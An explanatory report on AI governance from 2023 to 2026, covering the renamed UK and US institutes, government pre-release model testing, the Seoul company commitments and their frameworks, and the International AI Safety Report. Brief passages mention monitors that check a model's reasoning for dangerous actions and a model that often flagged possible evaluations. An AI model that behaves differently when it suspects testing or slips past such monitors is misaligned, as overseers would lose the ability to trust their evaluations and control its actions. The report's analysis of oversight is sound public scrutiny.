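On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling through other programmes. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

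Kyle used "security" in a new sense. In the founding paper of 2023, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers, but most of Kyle's examples were of people using AI to attack others. He also kept loss of control as a concern, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", which may involve no human attacker. "Security" now covered nearly everything in the narrow sense of "safety", and fairness was the main omission.

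It is harder to tell how much work stopped. The 2024 Sonnet test hadn't covered bias, so the new name partly described what the institute was already doing. Some research on AI's social effects continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Testing before and after release also continued, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 systems studied over two years, still describes the field as "AI safety and security research".

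The American change, in June 2025, was more openly hostile to the old agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. He wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which left less room for work on loss of control, because that risk was mostly a prediction in 2025.

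In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One member, the Australian AI Safety Institute, still had the word in its name when it made an agreement with the British institute in May 2026.

### Washington goes first

The Trump administration had dropped the word "safety", but an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

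Events that month cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had described a shift of power from the companies to the government. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

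Officials finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the government tested for, or what happened to a model that did badly.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the United States had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had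 already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. This was the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in software could find them in American government systems, and officials might reasonably want to repair those first. But this would justify a short delay, with a date on which the British could start. No such date appears in the published accounts. Britain couldn't insist on one, because its access depended on the companies' consent, and the companies now had to consider their own government's wishes.

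The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The gap in access was probably longer than 17 days, since Anthropic had held back a model before the story broke. Testing resumed, and the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model that so often flagged a possible evaluation.

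### The institute's new home

By then the institute was also changing departments. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's web page for the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham in November still listed the institute under the old department.

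The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister. It also partly reverses the separation of November 2023, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible for both testing AI and finding uses for it in public services. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, unrelated to the one of 2023, is meant to use AI to support growth and improve public services. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the new taskforce's security adviser. Neither announcement gave the institute any power to demand a model.

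## The Seoul company commitments and the International AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Institutes left it to developers to act on test results. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments asked companies to decide in advance which risks they would not take. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, the opening day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined: the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

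### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and monitor how close its models come to them;
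- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do so;
- publish a safety framework setting all this out by the Paris summit.

The fourth promise went further than anything governments had promised at Bletchley, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a product. Each company set its own thresholds, which determined how often the promise would apply. Companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and no inspector to check compliance.

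The frameworks only had to cover severe risks. Under a separate list of good practices, companies would "prioritize research on" societal risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed the commitments, thought of safety differently. In the government's announcement, he named disinformation, data security and bias among "the most pressing concerns".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written the kind of document that the governments wanted. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on these companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the signing.

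### A threshold in use

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is a good example of a framework in operation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025 although the governments at Bletchley had been especially concerned about disinformation.

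Each category has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In the cyber category, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a broad goal.

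On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to check the model's written reasoning and flag dangerous actions for review. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. By 1 September, further evidence had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards, and by November the public could use an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

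This is roughly what the Seoul text called for. OpenAI set a threshold before any of its models came near it, and told the public when one reached it. But OpenAI also chose the threshold, designed the internal tests, and judged whether the new safeguards were good enough to allow a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. They can act without the company's Safety Advisory Group, though the board can overrule them.

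The company can also change the framework while applying it. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, and put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, happened during an OpenAI model evaluation and didn't involve Astra. OpenAI did not use the rewrite to escape the finding on Astra, which it confirmed two weeks later. The Seoul commitments would not have stopped it from doing so, because they let companies revise their approach as long as they publish their reasons.

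### Who kept the promise

By March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The table also draws on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
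| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A different document | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The number of companies with published frameworks was still twelve when METR updated its study in December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that five companies from other countries had not either. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai.

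The published frameworks were mostly thin. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. The median was 6% for measures against loss of control, one of the main worries at Bletchley. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good safety practices and a vague document would score badly. Cohere's score may also reflect Gomez's different view of which risks matter most.

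A company that matched its best-scoring competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. This is strong evidence that companies could have promised more, because at least one company had already made each of the promises behind that score.

Some promises also became weaker. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. The later version dropped a commitment to outside testing of the company's safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a worrying acceleration in AI research. In September the company replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check.

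Anthropic made the most prominent change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral pledge from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), recounts that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. An Anthropic executive said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

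Anthropic published its reasoning at length, as the Seoul text requires, but the change is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't keep below the threshold. That promise makes no exception for what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Its seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, the highest grade among the nine companies they assessed, but one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

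Outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that independent reviewers should check. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to such reviews by then, though Anthropic's cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

### Whose thresholds?

In older safety-critical industries, the manufacturer doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, and the manufacturer must show that its design meets that figure. No AI framework contains anything comparable. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", although the Seoul signatories had accepted that it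 "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed a threshold. Critics can fairly object that companies have taken the word "safety" from engineering without adopting its discipline.

Part of this is excusable, because the aviation figure is based on decades of flights and accidents, while nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help someone start a pandemic. But this doesn't explain the lack of internal auditors and senior risk officers, which banks and nuclear operators have had for years. The median score for this kind of governance was only 20%, although the best answers combined would have earned 75%.

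Thresholds that depend on competitors' models are harder to defend. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. If every company reasons like this, each can treat the others' dangerous models as a reason to release its own.

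At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The statement from the Paris summit nine months later didn't include any thresholds.

Defenders of the commitments saw them as a start. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the British announcement but wrote that "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay the foundation for national laws. This largely happened. GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give their frameworks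 to the AI Office.

Legislators used the voluntary commitments as a working model, and some companies now face penalties for breaking rules they wrote themselves. The laws have the same weakness as the commitments. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones, unless the law also specifies what the rules must contain or who must check them. An Illinois law, SB 315, partly addresses this by requiring independent audits.

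### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also wanted an agreed account of the evidence, and commissioned what is now the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, chairs it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two short "key updates" followed in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026.

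More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore have less power over the report than over the UN climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line.

Britain, China, India and France were among the 29. The United States backed the January 2025 edition but not this one. Nominating a panel member doesn't commit a government to the findings.

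The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes. It can still reach uncomfortable conclusions, such as the finding, highlighted in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that safety practices aren't keeping up with what AI can do, but it doesn't tell governments whether to respond with a law, a treaty or more research. When Bengio called for regulation at Seoul, he was giving his own view.

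The International AI Safety Report covers "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. The Seoul commitments use the term "frontier AI", which can stop applying to a model once its rivals overtake it, even though the model is still general-purpose. Both terms exclude single-purpose tools.

The first full edition divided the risks into three classes. Malicious use included fake content, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions included unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks came from the wide use of AI and included job losses, loss of privacy, copyright infringement and environmental damage. This was the broadest meaning of "safety" in any of the projects that began at Bletchley, and it was much closer to what Kamala Harris had asked for than the frameworks were.

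The 2026 edition keeps the three classes but covers less within them, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Job losses and threats to people's autonomy have their own sections, but bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer do. The title, however, has become broader. The interim edition was called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the shorter name, *International AI Safety Report*, dates from January 2025. The 2026 edition kept that name after the summits and the British and American institutes had all dropped "safety" from theirs.

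Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion and doesn't try to settle it. The January 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems of the time couldn't cause loss of control. Experts disagreed about the following several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. This approach is honest, and it kept people with very different views working on one document. It also allows ministers who want to act and ministers who don't to cite the same passage.

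The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber operations in a way that would favour attackers over defenders. The February 2026 edition reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their attacks, and that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the flaws in real software. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

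That edition soon needed updating too. In April 2026 Anthropic said a model called Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.
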